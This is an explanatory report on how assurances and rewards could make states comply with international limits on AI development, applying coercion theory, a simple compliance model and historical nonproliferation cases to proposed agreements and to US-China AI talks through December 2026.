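# Assurances and Rewards for Compliance in International AI Agreements

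## Threats, assurances and rewards in proposed AI agreements

An international AI agreement is a pact in which states accept limits on how they develop artificial intelligence and agree to act against states that exceed them. As of December 2026 no such pact is in force, although researchers have published drafts and the United States and China have begun to talk about AI risk. Much of the drafting concerns the limits and how states would verify each other's compliance. Assurances and rewards concern what happens to a state that obeys a demand to stop. An assurance is a promise that a state that complies will not suffer the threatened harm, and a reward is an additional benefit for complying.

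The ideas of assurances and rewards come from the study of coercion, which developed around nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Political scientists have since applied it to sanctions and nuclear proliferation. Its terms fit AI fairly well, but several sound alike and mean different things.

### The promise inside a threat

Coercion is the use of a conditional threat to change what another state does. The state or coalition that makes the threat is the coercer, and the state it threatens is the target. In an AI agreement, the enforcing states would be the coercers. Coercion is called deterrence when it demands that the target not start something, and compellence when it demands that the target stop or undo something.

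The economist Thomas Schelling, who coined the word "compellence" in *Arms and Influence* (1966), pointed out that every coercive threat also contains a promise. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also understands "if you stop, I won't", which the speaker may leave unsaid. An intruder who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop, and may do better to attack.

*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025), a study of how states have tried to stop others from building nuclear weapons, describes coercion as having at least three components: a threatened punishment, a demand that specifies how to avoid it, and an assurance that meeting the demand will avert it. Pauly calls the third component coercive assurance. Without a demand, a threat is only a warning. During the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, someone asked a senior Bush administration official what lesson Iran should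 draw from the war, and the official replied, "Take a number." Whether or not Tehran believed the threat, the official had named nothing Iran could do to avoid becoming a target.

An assurance can be unspoken and far from certain. Pauly calls every concession a bet, and a target may accept a fair risk of punishment after complying if defiance looks worse. But he does not expect a target to concede once it has concluded that it will be punished regardless.

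Assurances are usually harder to give in compellence than in deterrence. In deterrence, the coercer only has to refrain from acting while the target complies. In compellence, the coercer has often already imposed a harm, such as sanctions, and promises to lift it once the target complies. Keeping that promise requires the coercer to act, perhaps against domestic opposition. AI agreements would involve both. A ban on training models above a proposed ceiling would serve as deterrence for a country that has never trained a large model, but as a demand to stop for a country whose companies already train models above the ceiling. The second country's government would therefore have to believe the kind of assurance that is harder to give.

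Governments talk about threats far more than about assurances. Pauly counted both in the National Security Strategy documents that the United States has issued since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats. Scholars have also paid more attention to threats, which he attributes partly to the field's early focus on deterrence and partly to the Cold War, when the pressing problem was convincing people that the United States would risk nuclear war for its allies. American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts, and stronger states in general have got what they demanded in 36 percent of cases. These figures alone do not show that assurances were missing. Presumably some threats were bluffs and some demands were too large for any government to accept, and a threat so effective that nobody tests it may not be counted.

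### Other promises with similar names

A coercive assurance differs from what Pauly calls ally reassurance, though the two are easy to confuse. Ally reassurance is a pledge to do something, such as "I will defend you," and carries no threat against the state that receives it. The standard case is the American commitment to fight for its treaty partners.

A coercive assurance is conditional, unlike the general professions of peaceful intent that rivals often make through, for instance, declarations of neutrality or nonaggression pacts. A coercer cannot honestly claim to mean no harm, because it does intend harm if the target defies it. It has to convince the target that it will strike if defied and hold back if obeyed, and its efforts to make the threat convincing tend to undermine the assurance. Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma.

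A security guarantee is a promise to defend a state, or not to attack it, that lasts beyond the immediate dispute. The term therefore covers some of what Pauly counts as ally reassurance and some of what he counts as reassurance between states that are not allies. A security guarantee is broader than a coercive assurance such as "We will not bomb this data centre if you shut it down", which applies to a single dispute. A guarantee such as "We will not attack you" is supposed to hold in later disputes too, including those unrelated to AI.

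A reward, or inducement, is a benefit given for compliance, and many writers count sanctions relief as one. Pauly objects that lifting a sanction ends a punishment rather than giving a gift. Suppose that exporting states stop selling AI chips to a country until it opens an undeclared data centre to inspectors. When the country opens the site and sales resume, it has only what it had before the dispute, and the exporters have kept a coercive assurance. If they also gave it time on a jointly run computing cluster, that would be a reward.

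The distinction between assurances and rewards is less clear in practice than in the example, because it depends on the baseline. A country that has lived under chip export controls for years before any agreement will probably regard their removal as the end of a punishment. The exporters will probably regard it as a concession, and may have to defend it as one to their own legislatures. The distinction is still useful because assurances and rewards address different doubts. A target that expects sanctions to continue whatever it does has a reason to defy the coercer, and Pauly argues that side payments do not remove that suspicion. A large enough payment might still persuade such a target to comply, but only if it considers the coercer more likely to pay than to lift the sanctions.

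All these promises can run into a commitment problem, in which a party would gain by breaking its promise later, so others doubt the promise now. Concessions themselves can create the temptation to break a promise. When Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it also lost its border fortifications, which made it easier to threaten. The Kingdom of Hawaii signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876, and its sugar industry came to depend on American importers. When the agreement came up for renewal, the United States used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor.

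Pauly treats doubts about coercive assurance as a special, more immediate kind of commitment problem, in which the target worries that the threatened punishment will be imposed even if it complies. The Hawaiian case concerns how a concession affects a state's position years later. The two problems have different remedies, and a promise not to punish a state that complies may do nothing to ease its worry about its later position.

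### Limits, penalties and the fears of a restrained state

The proposals would mainly limit training compute, the specialised chips that provide it, and some research. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations. States with more than a small number of the specialised chips would have to locate them, count them and keep them in monitored facilities. The research limits would chiefly cover work on better algorithms, which could otherwise make up for the smaller training runs.

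Writers have proposed enforcing agreements through economic sanctions, measures such as visa bans, and chip denial, in which exporting states refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them. As a last resort, they have proposed directly disrupting a forbidden project, up to and including sabotage.

Scher and colleagues also briefly mention that states that join might be rewarded with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They expect the United States and China to lead the coalition and most other countries to follow. That would produce two different coercive relationships. In one, the two powers together press a weaker state to join or to stop, which resembles the nuclear cases Pauly studied. In the other, each power is both coercer and target, monitoring its partner and holding penalties in reserve. The historical record is less useful for understanding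 the second relationship, because most of the evidence on how targets respond to assurances comes from strong states threatening weak ones.

One fear for a state that has accepted limits on its AI development is that it might fall behind a rival that signed the agreement but kept working in secret. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so even a fairly short deception could matter. They write that all parties will want "assurance" that nobody is running a hidden project, and most of their design, including chip tracking, inspections and whistleblower protection, is meant to provide it. Assurance in this sense is information about what other parties are doing, not a promise about what the states enforcing the agreement will do.

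The restrained state may also fear that it will be punished or attacked even if it complies. It could halt its training runs and admit inspectors, then find that the sanctions stay, that a new demand has replaced the old one, or that a member of the coalition strikes its data centres. Better verification does not remove this fear, because the state is unsure what the other states intend to do once they know it has complied. Pauly notes that governments often began nuclear programmes because they feared for their security, and then the enemies they feared demanded that they give those programmes up. A government that regards advanced AI as protection against a stronger rival would be in much the same position.

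Designing an agreement to ease one of the two fears can also worsen the other. Severe, fast penalties reassure a state that worries about others cheating, but they alarm the same state when it imagines being accused.

### The US-China talks as of December 2026

No one can yet give a coercive assurance, because neither government has publicly accepted a limit for the other to enforce. China and the United States did discuss AI in September 2026, during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported, citing China's commerce ministry, that this was the first AI dialogue under that trade mechanism, and that it ran alongside talks on tariff reductions and on new councils for trade and investment. This setting may matter later, because a government that negotiates over AI and tariffs in the same talks has some reason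 to wonder whether giving way on one would spare it pressure on the other.

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days. The White House said the two governments had agreed to a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence", and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to disclose. China announced the same two steps, and its state news agency, Xinhua, put the next round of the dialogue in November (*Urgent*, 2026).

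About a week before that month's summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue's purpose in somewhat more detail. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would share methods of testing AI systems and set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents.

After the leaders met on November 19, Donald Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Thorbecke (2026) reported on December 1 in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent added that the leaders had agreed AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, which Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, considered about the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation. The Chinese account gives even less detail. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts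 to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer communication and coordination against its safety risks and for keeping it under human control. The article does not use the word "guardrails" or mention a separate session of the AI dialogue.

In the vocabulary of coercion, the two governments' arrangement so far is closest to reassurance between rivals. An incident channel lets one side explain that an alarming event was an accident, which is useful now and would probably be useful under a binding agreement too. But the public accounts contain no limit on training, chips or research and no penalty for exceeding one, so they also contain no promise about what would follow compliance. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a news article on the September visit, reported that the two leaders planned to meet again before the end of the year at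 an international summit in the United States.

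## Why a state may defy a threat it believes

A government that believes a threat still has to work out what will happen if it gives in. Suppose the states enforcing an AI agreement tell a government to stop a large training run, and warn that they will cut off its supply of AI chips if it refuses. The government has to compare the outcomes of complying and refusing, both of which are uncertain.

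### The compliance condition

Let S be what the training run is worth to the government, and H the harm it would suffer from losing the chips. If it defies the coalition, it keeps S but runs some chance, p, of suffering H. On average, then, defiance is worth S − pH. If it complies, it gives up the run, and there is still some chance, q, that the coalition cuts off the chips anyway. The coalition may also have offered a reward worth R, which has a chance r of arriving. Compliance is therefore worth rR − qH. The government does better by complying if rR − qH is greater than S − pH, which rearranges to the compliance condition:

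(p − q)H + rR > S

The first term uses the gap between p and q because a threat gives a state reason to comply only to the extent that complying makes the harm less likely. Suppose there is no reward, H is 100 and S is 50. If the government puts the chance of punishment at 0.8 after defiance and 0.2 after compliance, the left-hand side is 0.6 × 100 = 60. This is more than 50, so the government complies.

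Now suppose the coalition's members try to remove any doubt about their resolve by passing sanctions laws and moving aircraft within range of the data centre. The government now thinks it is almost certain to be punished if it defies them, so p rises to 0.95. But it also begins to suspect that the coalition means to cripple it whatever it does, so q rises to 0.5. The left-hand side is now 0.45 × 100 = 45, which is less than 50, so the government defies the threat even though it believes it more firmly than before.

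Making the threat more believable would not be enough to secure compliance. With q at 0.5, even certain punishment would raise the left-hand side only to 50, which leaves the government indifferent. The coalition could instead threaten something worse, since the government would comply at the same odds once H passed about 111. It could also offer a reward with an expected value above 5, or lower q to 0.4, which would raise the left-hand side to 55. If p and q are equal, however, the first term is zero, and no threat, however severe, gives the government a reason to comply.

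Governments do not make decisions by filling in numbers like these, and the condition leaves things out. It assumes that the harm is the same in both cases, although a state that has just given up a military asset may suffer more from an attack than before. S has to include everything the state loses by complying, including any reputation or later bargaining power. Perhaps most important, p, q and r are the target's estimates, so a coercer may sincerely intend to hold back and still face a target that puts q at 0.5.

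### The assurance dilemma

Pauly draws the same comparison as a pair of game trees. The first shows how scholars have usually thought about coercion. The coercer decides whether to make a threat, and the target decides whether to concede or defy. If the target defies, the coercer either punishes it or backs down. If the target concedes, the game ends in peace, so the only chance of punishment the target has to estimate is p. In the second tree, the coercer also decides whether to punish after the target concedes, so a target that looks ahead has to estimate q as well.

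Theorists left the extra branch out because punishing also hurts the punisher. Sanctions reduce its trade, and military strikes put its forces at risk. A coercer that already has what it wanted should therefore avoid punishing, which would put q close to zero. This reasoning holds if the coercer is a single actor, its preferences stay the same, and it wants only what it has demanded.

Many coercers may punish a state even after it complies. Some have already decided on war and use negotiation as cover, as Japan did in 1941 when it kept negotiating with the United States after choosing to fight. Others expect to gain more than they lose by punishing. In 1975, after Cambodia seized the American ship Mayaguez and its crew of forty, Henry Kissinger pressed for air strikes even after the crew's release was secure. Pauly reads the minutes as showing that Kissinger wanted to set an example for other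 would-be hostage-takers. A coercer with no such motive may still punish because it has tied several demands to one punishment, cannot restrain its partners or its own legislature, or learns something alarming from the concession.

The dilemma arises because the steps that raise p tend to raise q. Both can rise gradually as a coercer grows stronger, because strength makes a threat easier to carry out and leaves less to stop the coercer from hurting a target that has complied. They can also rise abruptly, as when a leader makes a threat convincing by taking a step that also gives someone else the decision to punish.

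China's entry into the Korean War is a possible example. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro) cites research on Mao Zedong's telegrams from the autumn of 1950, when American forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. The crossing left little doubt about American power or willingness to use it. It also convinced Mao that the United States had aggressive aims, and he dismissed the promises of restraint that followed. If war was coming anyway, he had little to gain by staying out.

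Pauly doubts that a coercer can always solve this problem by softening the threat to some moderate level. A softer threat may lower p as much as q, leaving the gap between them unchanged. The coercer needs to lower q while keeping p roughly the same.

### How often threats succeed

The low success rates that Pauly collects make the dilemma plausible because they suggest that strength does not secure compliance. His figure for stronger states in general comes from the political scientist Todd Sechser. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change the material status quo and threatened military force if it refused. Targets complied in full in 41.4 percent of them.

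Challengers that outspent their targets militarily got full compliance in 36.2 percent of episodes (59 of 163), compared with 59.6 percent (28 of 47) for challengers that did not. Nuclear-armed states threatening states without nuclear weapons succeeded in 18.2 percent of attempts (6 of 33).

These are raw comparisons, and Sechser warns that they cannot replace an analysis that controls for other differences. A weaker state presumably threatens a stronger one only when it has a special reason to expect success, and a stronger state may demand more. Either of these could produce the pattern, as could a high q.

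Coercion looks much more successful in nuclear disputes. Pauly counts 21 attempts to force a state to give up or limit a nuclear programme and finds concessions in 15 of them, or 71 percent. He thinks this is partly because coercers have been inventive about assurances in these disputes, though he does not treat the rate as evidence for his theory. The rate is not comparable with Sechser's figures, because Pauly counts any nuclear concession as a success, even a partial or temporary one, while Sechser requires compliance with the main substance of the demand.

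### An experiment with an imagined Chinese threat

Historical cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what changed a target's mind. Cebul and colleagues therefore ran an online survey experiment in March 2018 with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans, and randomly varied the features they wanted to study.

Each respondent played a foreign policy adviser to a fictional American president in 2025. In the story, China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, a small uninhabited chain that Japan administers and calls the Senkaku Islands. China threatens to take "more active measures" if the United States refuses, which the president's experts interpret as harassing and possibly fighting American patrols in waters near China. China's leader also offers an assurance, saying that he looks forward to peaceful relations once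 the dispute is resolved.

The first random change was which country had military superiority in the area and would win a conflict there. Some respondents read that it was the United States, and others that it was China. The second was China's record of keeping agreements. All respondents read that China and Vietnam had agreed in 2020 to divide another disputed island chain, the Paracels. Some then read that China had kept to the deal, and others that it had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate.

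Respondents chose one of four responses to the demand, from accepting it to rejecting it even if more than 100 Americans died. They then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, and how likely it was to challenge the American military presence later even if the United States gave in. The two ratings correspond roughly to p and q. The table gives the estimated effect of each change, in points on the relevant scale, after adjusting for respondents' politics, age, income and other characteristics. A higher number in the middle column means more confidence that China would leave the United States alone after a concession.

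| Change in the story | Belief in China's threat | Belief in China's assurance | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is militarily superior | +0.45 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | −0.07 (not statistically significant) | +0.35 | −0.25 |

Chinese military superiority made the threat more believable and the assurance less so, as the assurance dilemma implies. A record of restraint made the assurance more believable without making the threat noticeably less so. In the compliance condition, such a record lowered q and left p roughly unchanged, which helps a coercer. Cebul and colleagues estimate that a record of restraint made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

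Power nevertheless helped China on balance. It raised belief in the threat about twice as much as it lowered belief in the assurance, and respondents facing a stronger China were more willing to give in. So the experiment supports the claim that power has a drawback for coercers, but not that the drawback usually outweighs the benefit. The researchers suggest that the result depended on respondents' initial beliefs. The median respondent thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat, which left plenty of room for p to rise. Against a target that is already sure it will be punished for defiance, more power might mainly raise q. They did not test this, but it would matter for an AI coalition led by the United States and China, whose combined threats a smaller state would probably believe from the start.

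One weakness of the experiment is that its respondents were members of the public, and leaders may reason differently. Cebul and colleagues argue that leaders tend to think further ahead than ordinary citizens, so they should care at least as much about what happens after a concession. In an online supplement, *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances, Supplemental Appendix* (2021), they repeated the analysis on the 296 respondents over forty with a college degree. The effect of China's record on willingness to resist was about 50 percent larger than in the full sample, while the effect of its power was smaller and no longer statistically significant. These results are mildly encouraging for the theory, but the group was small, the estimates are imprecise, and the respondents were still members of the public.

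The wording may also have inflated the effect of China's record. Respondents who read that China had pressed for new terms also read that Vietnam doubted China would ever be satisfied with a compromise, which comes close to telling them what to think of the assurance. Respondents also chose a response before rating the threat and the assurance, so some may have given ratings that justified the choice they had already made. This order makes it harder to be sure that belief in the assurance produced the effect of China's record on willingness to resist, though it does not undermine the effect itself, since the researchers assigned the record at random.

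Finally, the assurance question asked about Chinese pressure "at a later date", whereas Pauly is chiefly concerned with whether the threatened punishment will directly follow the concession. The experiment shows that people care about avoiding later pressure, but it is weaker evidence on whether they worry that conceding won't prevent the punishment already threatened.

### Weak threats, excessive demands and reputation

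Threats can fail for reasons that have little to do with q. The simplest is that p or H is too low, because the target thinks the coercer is bluffing or believes it can bear the punishment. Sechser's data offer some support for this. Challengers that mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres got full compliance in half of episodes, compared with 12.5 percent for those that did neither. States probably mobilise more often when they care more about the outcome, so these shows of force may not explain the whole difference. But if they mainly persuaded targets that they would be attacked whether or not they complied, we would expect challengers that mobilised to succeed less often than those that didn't.

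The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain offers a less obvious version of the weak-threat explanation in *Cheap Threats*. She argues that drones, contractors and a volunteer army have made force so easy for the United States to use that threatening it no longer shows much determination. She reports that American threats worked 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a review of the book, points out that these percentages are based on 19 cases. He disputes three of the Cold War successes, and counting them as failures lowers the Cold War rate to 27 percent.

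He also doubts the logic, since a target has little reason to question a threat that can be carried out with almost no sacrifice. In his view, the United States makes its limits too clear. Muammar Qaddafi could defy American demands in 2011 partly because Barack Obama had publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya. A target in that position may be sure it will be bombed and still expect to survive, so p is high and H is tolerable.

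Another explanation is that coercers ask for too much, which makes S large. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser describes a coercer that wants the largest concession it can get but faces a greater risk of war if it demands more. At the extreme, a leader told to give up power may have nothing to gain by complying, even if the assurance is fully believable. Pauly accepts that this happens. He attributes Libya's defiance between 1986 and 1998 to its correct belief that the United States wanted its government gone. He thinks assurance became the main obstacle only after Washington dropped that aim.

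An AI agreement could run into the same difficulty. A government that regards advanced AI as the basis of its future security and wealth might value its continued development very highly. In that case, a smaller demand, such as a cap on the size of training runs, might do more to secure compliance than a better promise.

Sechser's own explanation for the failures of strong states is that targets resist to build a reputation for toughness. In the crisis bargaining model in *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010), a state that gives in appears easy to coerce and invites further demands. Sechser gives the example of Finland, which refused Soviet demands in 1939 even though this led to war with a far stronger neighbour. A challenger could compensate for the damage to the target's reputation by demanding less or paying more, but Sechser argues that strong challengers are especially likely to underestimate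 the damage and so offer too little. In the compliance condition, the lost reputation is part of S, and a reward can offset it.

*Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018), a later study of more than 200 threats, found support for the further prediction that states value their reputations less, and are more willing to give in, when they do not expect future challenges.

Cebul and colleagues think the same behaviour has a simpler cause. The target expects the challenger to come back with intolerable demands whatever it does, so it resists to keep what it has for as long as it can. Unlike the target in Sechser's account, it has given up hope that standing firm will discourage the next demand.

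The 2018 experiment cannot distinguish between the two accounts. Both imply that Americans would be more willing to concede to a China that had kept its word to Vietnam, because it was less likely to make new demands. The difference matters when designing an agreement. A target worried about its reputation might accept a discreet payment or a smaller demand, but one that expects endless demands is likely to want something that stops the coercer from making them.

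### Iran in 2003

Iran's behaviour after the American invasion of Iraq counts against a strong version of the assurance argument, which holds that a target will not concede unless the coercer works to reassure it. In October 2003 Iran suspended uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing, and pledged to follow stricter inspection rules. It also secretly dissolved the organisation running the AMAD Plan, its project to build five nuclear warheads. Work stopped on a tunnel complex meant to house equipment for making bomb cores.

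The United States had offered Iran no assurances. American forces had just overrun Iraq in about three weeks, in a war Washington justified partly by citing weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Iran did have such a programme. US troops were also in Afghanistan, on Iran's eastern border, and the Bush administration spoke as if there were no limit to what it might do next. Pauly concludes that Iran conceded out of fear, and acknowledges that the episode is largely inconsistent with his theory.

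The compliance condition can accommodate Iran's concessions. Iran faced invasion and the overthrow of its government, so H was enormous, while the concessions left much of its nuclear expertise intact, so S was fairly small. Suppose, for illustration, that H is 1,000 and S is 50. A government that sees a 50 percent chance of invasion if it defies and a 40 percent chance if it complies still has good reason to comply, because 0.1 × 1,000 is 100, which is more than 50. It does not have to trust the coercer much, as long as it thinks conceding improves its odds enough to justify the sacrifice.

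This preserves a weaker version of the argument, but if every concession counts as proof that the target saw some gap between p and q, no concession could ever count against the theory. The claim that a target needs to see some advantage in complying is close to true by definition. Historical cases can be used to test whether efforts to reassure a target bring concessions that threats alone would not, and in 2003 Iran made real concessions without any such effort.

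But Iran's concessions were incomplete. According to Pauly, some Iranian officials wanted to give way and others wanted to race for a weapon, and the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, chose a middle course. Files that Israeli intelligence stole in 2018 show that Iran split its research, continuing work with civilian uses in the open and hiding the rest. Iran also reportedly sent Washington a letter offering to negotiate over its nuclear programme and regional security. Iran's first request was that the United States not interfere directly to change its political system, but Washington did not reply to the letter.

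Iran then negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, but the United States stayed out, so the Europeans could not promise American restraint. Meanwhile the threat receded, as American ground forces were tied down fighting an insurgency in Iraq. Iran rejected the Europeans' final offer in August 2005 and soon resumed enrichment work. Because the threat had weakened while the assurance was still missing, the collapse of the talks does not show which mattered more. Later years offer a better comparison. After the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal, sanctions about as painful as those that preceded the deal did not make Iran yield.

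How Iran complied in 2003 may matter as much for an AI agreement as the fact that it did. A government frightened into closing a data centre could keep its researchers together and move their work somewhere less visible. Inspectors can find a building full of chips more easily than a small team working on better algorithms.

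## Finding out why the target expects punishment anyway

Anyone designing assurances for an AI agreement should begin by finding out what the target is afraid of. A coalition may learn that a government sees a 50 percent chance of punishment even if it complies, and still not know how to lower that chance. If the government expects a hostile legislature to keep sanctions in place, a promise from the president will do little. If it fears what inspectors will find in its records, a promise from the legislature won't help much either.

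The causes Pauly identifies fall into four groups: an insincere coercer, several demands tied to one punishment, spoilers on the coercer's own side, and concessions that reveal past misconduct. Spoilers are allies or legislators who want more than the deal gives and can punish the target on their own.

When a coercer is insincere, the target is right to be afraid, and no diplomatic technique can solve the problem. In March 2003 the United States publicly gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq, while President George W. Bush privately held that American forces would go in even if Saddam left. A coercer in that position cannot give an honest assurance until it changes its aim. The remedies for the other three causes can also be evidence of sincerity, since a government looking for a pretext to attack has little reason to put political effort into separating its demands or restraining its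 allies.

### Several demands tied to one punishment

Schelling noticed this problem with his own children, who defied him if they saw that he was "mad already". South Africa's white-minority government similarly came to expect punishment from other countries anyway. From the mid-1970s, the United States and others pressed it to join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which would have barred it from building nuclear weapons and opened its facilities to inspectors. They were also pressing it to end apartheid, its system of racial separation and white rule.

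In August 1977, after Soviet satellites photographed a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, the United States warned South Africa of the "most serious consequences" if it went ahead. South Africa called off the test but went on to build six bombs, even though its officials had believed the threat. Its embassy in Washington reported that month that UN sanctions were now measurably nearer, but also thought American policy towards white-ruled southern Africa had a momentum that would be difficult to stop. "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty," said Andre Buys, describing the choice. He later chaired a working group on nuclear strategy at the state arms company.

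The two demands became harder to separate in 1986, when Congress overrode Ronald Reagan's veto and passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act. That year, an American envoy warned South Africa's foreign minister that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform. The five conditions Pauly lists for lifting the act's sanctions all concerned apartheid. So for most of the economic pain, p and q were nearly equal for the nuclear demand, and signing the treaty would have changed little.

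This is stronger evidence about why the pressure failed than about what would have worked. Reagan signalled in 1981 that he would not insist on majority rule, but he eased the nuclear demand at the same time, so nobody tested a separate nuclear demand backed by serious pressure. South Africa also had its own reasons to want a bomb, including fear of the Soviet-backed forces in Angola. Pauly attributes its eventual disarmament mainly to the white leadership's unwillingness to leave nuclear weapons to a Black-majority government. Separating the demands would also have meant offering an apartheid government economic relief in return for signing a nuclear treaty, and Congress had good moral reasons to refuse.

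Libya provides better evidence for the remedy. In the 1990s it was under pressure over its weapons programmes and the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In August 1998 the United States and Britain offered to end UN sanctions if Libya surrendered two suspects for trial, while American sanctions would stay tied to the weapons programmes. Libya handed over the suspects the following April, and the UN suspended its sanctions.

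Chip controls could easily become tied to several complaints in the same way. Suppose exporting states refuse to sell advanced chips to a country because it trains models above an agreed ceiling, its army uses AI, and its police use AI for surveillance. The country values access to the chips at 100. It puts the chance of losing them at 0.9 if it keeps training above the ceiling and 0.8 if it stops, since the other complaints would remain. The threat then adds only (0.9 − 0.8) × 100 = 10 to the compliance condition.

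Now suppose the exporters tie controls worth 40 to the training ceiling alone and keep the rest for the other disputes. If the country sees a 0.9 chance of facing those controls if it defies the demand and a 0.2 chance if it complies, the threat adds 0.7 × 40 = 28 to its incentive to comply. The other controls don't affect the comparison because the country expects the same loss from them either way. The threat is almost three times as strong as before, although it uses less than half of the exporters' leverage.

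The same chips can serve all three purposes. If exporters release a shipment because a country stopped a training run, its army could be using the chips the next month. Exporters might limit relief to a fixed number of chips in monitored data centres, although a defence ministry worried about that army would probably still object. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, warns that American complaints about China's trade practices, cyber espionage and human rights abuses could become entangled with deterrence over Taiwan. A demand about AI would add to these complaints.

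### Spoilers at home and among allies

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council kept severe economic sanctions on Iraq and tied them to the removal of its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. That year, Iraq secretly destroyed most of what it had not declared. France and Russia later wanted to ease the sanctions gradually in return for partial compliance, but the United States insisted on complete disarmament and could veto any change.

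Saddam recorded many of his meetings, and American forces captured the recordings in 2003. In one from early 1995, his deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, predicted that once the technical and legal objections were gone, Washington would find a political reason to keep the sanctions. Within about a year, Iraq's vice presidents were citing American domestic politics, including the coming election, as such a reason. These suspicions had some basis. Lee Feinstein, then a State Department official, later recalled that a hostile Congress would have attacked any drastic loosening of the sanctions. In March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said publicly that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq complied with its weapons obligations.

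Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In August 1998 he stopped cooperating. By then the United States, the leading coercer, was increasingly open about wanting a different government in Baghdad, so the problem went beyond a spoiler in the coalition. Congress made that official policy in October, and Pauly accepts that the size of the American demand was also an obstacle from then on.

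A coercer can deal with spoilers by winning them over, compensating them or shutting them out. In the secret talks with Libya in 2003, the United States and Britain mostly shut them out. Bush gave the negotiations to the CIA. John Bolton, a State Department official known for his hard line, learned of the deal only after Libya had announced it, and Israel was not told about the talks either. Before the first three-way meeting, in Geneva that April, a British officer rushed to divert the Libyan delegates because a former Israeli prime minister, Ehud Barak, had walked into the hotel's breakfast room. The Libyans, who were also worried about whom they were dealing with, insisted on seeing someone senior who was not an undercover intelligence officer, and Tony Blair sent a high-ranking official with a letter. Pauly acknowledges that there is less direct evidence of how Libya's leaders interpreted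 these efforts.

Secrecy would probably help an AI agreement less. It could protect the early talks, but chip companies, inspectors and legislatures would have to know about the result. A legislature could write chip controls into law, making them hard for a president to lift. A country that makes chipmaking equipment could stop servicing it, and an ally with a capable cyber force could sabotage a data centre. Negotiators would need to work out who can act without their permission and what each of them wants beyond the agreement. An ally that would settle for less than the agreement demands is not much of a danger, but one that wants its rival to have no advanced AI at all should either be a party to the deal or have something to lose by wrecking it. If the United States and China led the coalition, each could also be a spoiler for the other, since a small state that had satisfied American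 inspectors might still face further demands from Beijing.

### Concessions that reveal guilt

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) describes the problem Iraq's leaders faced between 1991 and 2003. New revelations about their weapons programmes and continued denial both made it less likely that sanctions would end. In 1991 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, successfully argued that Iraq should declare only what the UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already knew. Iraq destroyed records along with its weapons and later could not prove that the weapons were gone.

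In August 1995 Kamil defected to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Iraqi officials listed what he knew and disclosed it. They packed boxes of documents into a henhouse on his chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there, to make it seem that he alone had been hiding them. The CIA eventually concluded that this was a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. At the time it deepened distrust of Iraq, because the biological weapons work turned out to be more extensive than inspectors had suspected. The agency examined how it had misread Iraq in a retrospective that the National Security Archive dates to January 2006. According to excerpts published by Time, Iraq's habit of "cheat and retreat" had made it hard for analysts to take new statements at face value.

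Pauly and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about how much of this was Iraq's own doing. Braut-Hegghammer stresses that Saddam had trouble controlling his subordinates. According to the Belfer Center's notice for her seminar, *Cheater's Dilemma*, Iraqi officials acted as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995. Pauly thinks this account puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement and too little on coercers who failed to recognise the fear. The disagreement matters for an AI agreement because a promise from foreign governments won't persuade a laboratory director to disclose chips hidden out of fear of the director's own government.

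Libya had the same fear, and its coercers handled it better. American and British intelligence had penetrated the black-market network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani who sold nuclear technology, and knew that Libya was a customer. Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, worried that a confession would give the United States and Britain grounds to attack. When they first asked him about such weapons, in September 2003, he angrily denied having any.

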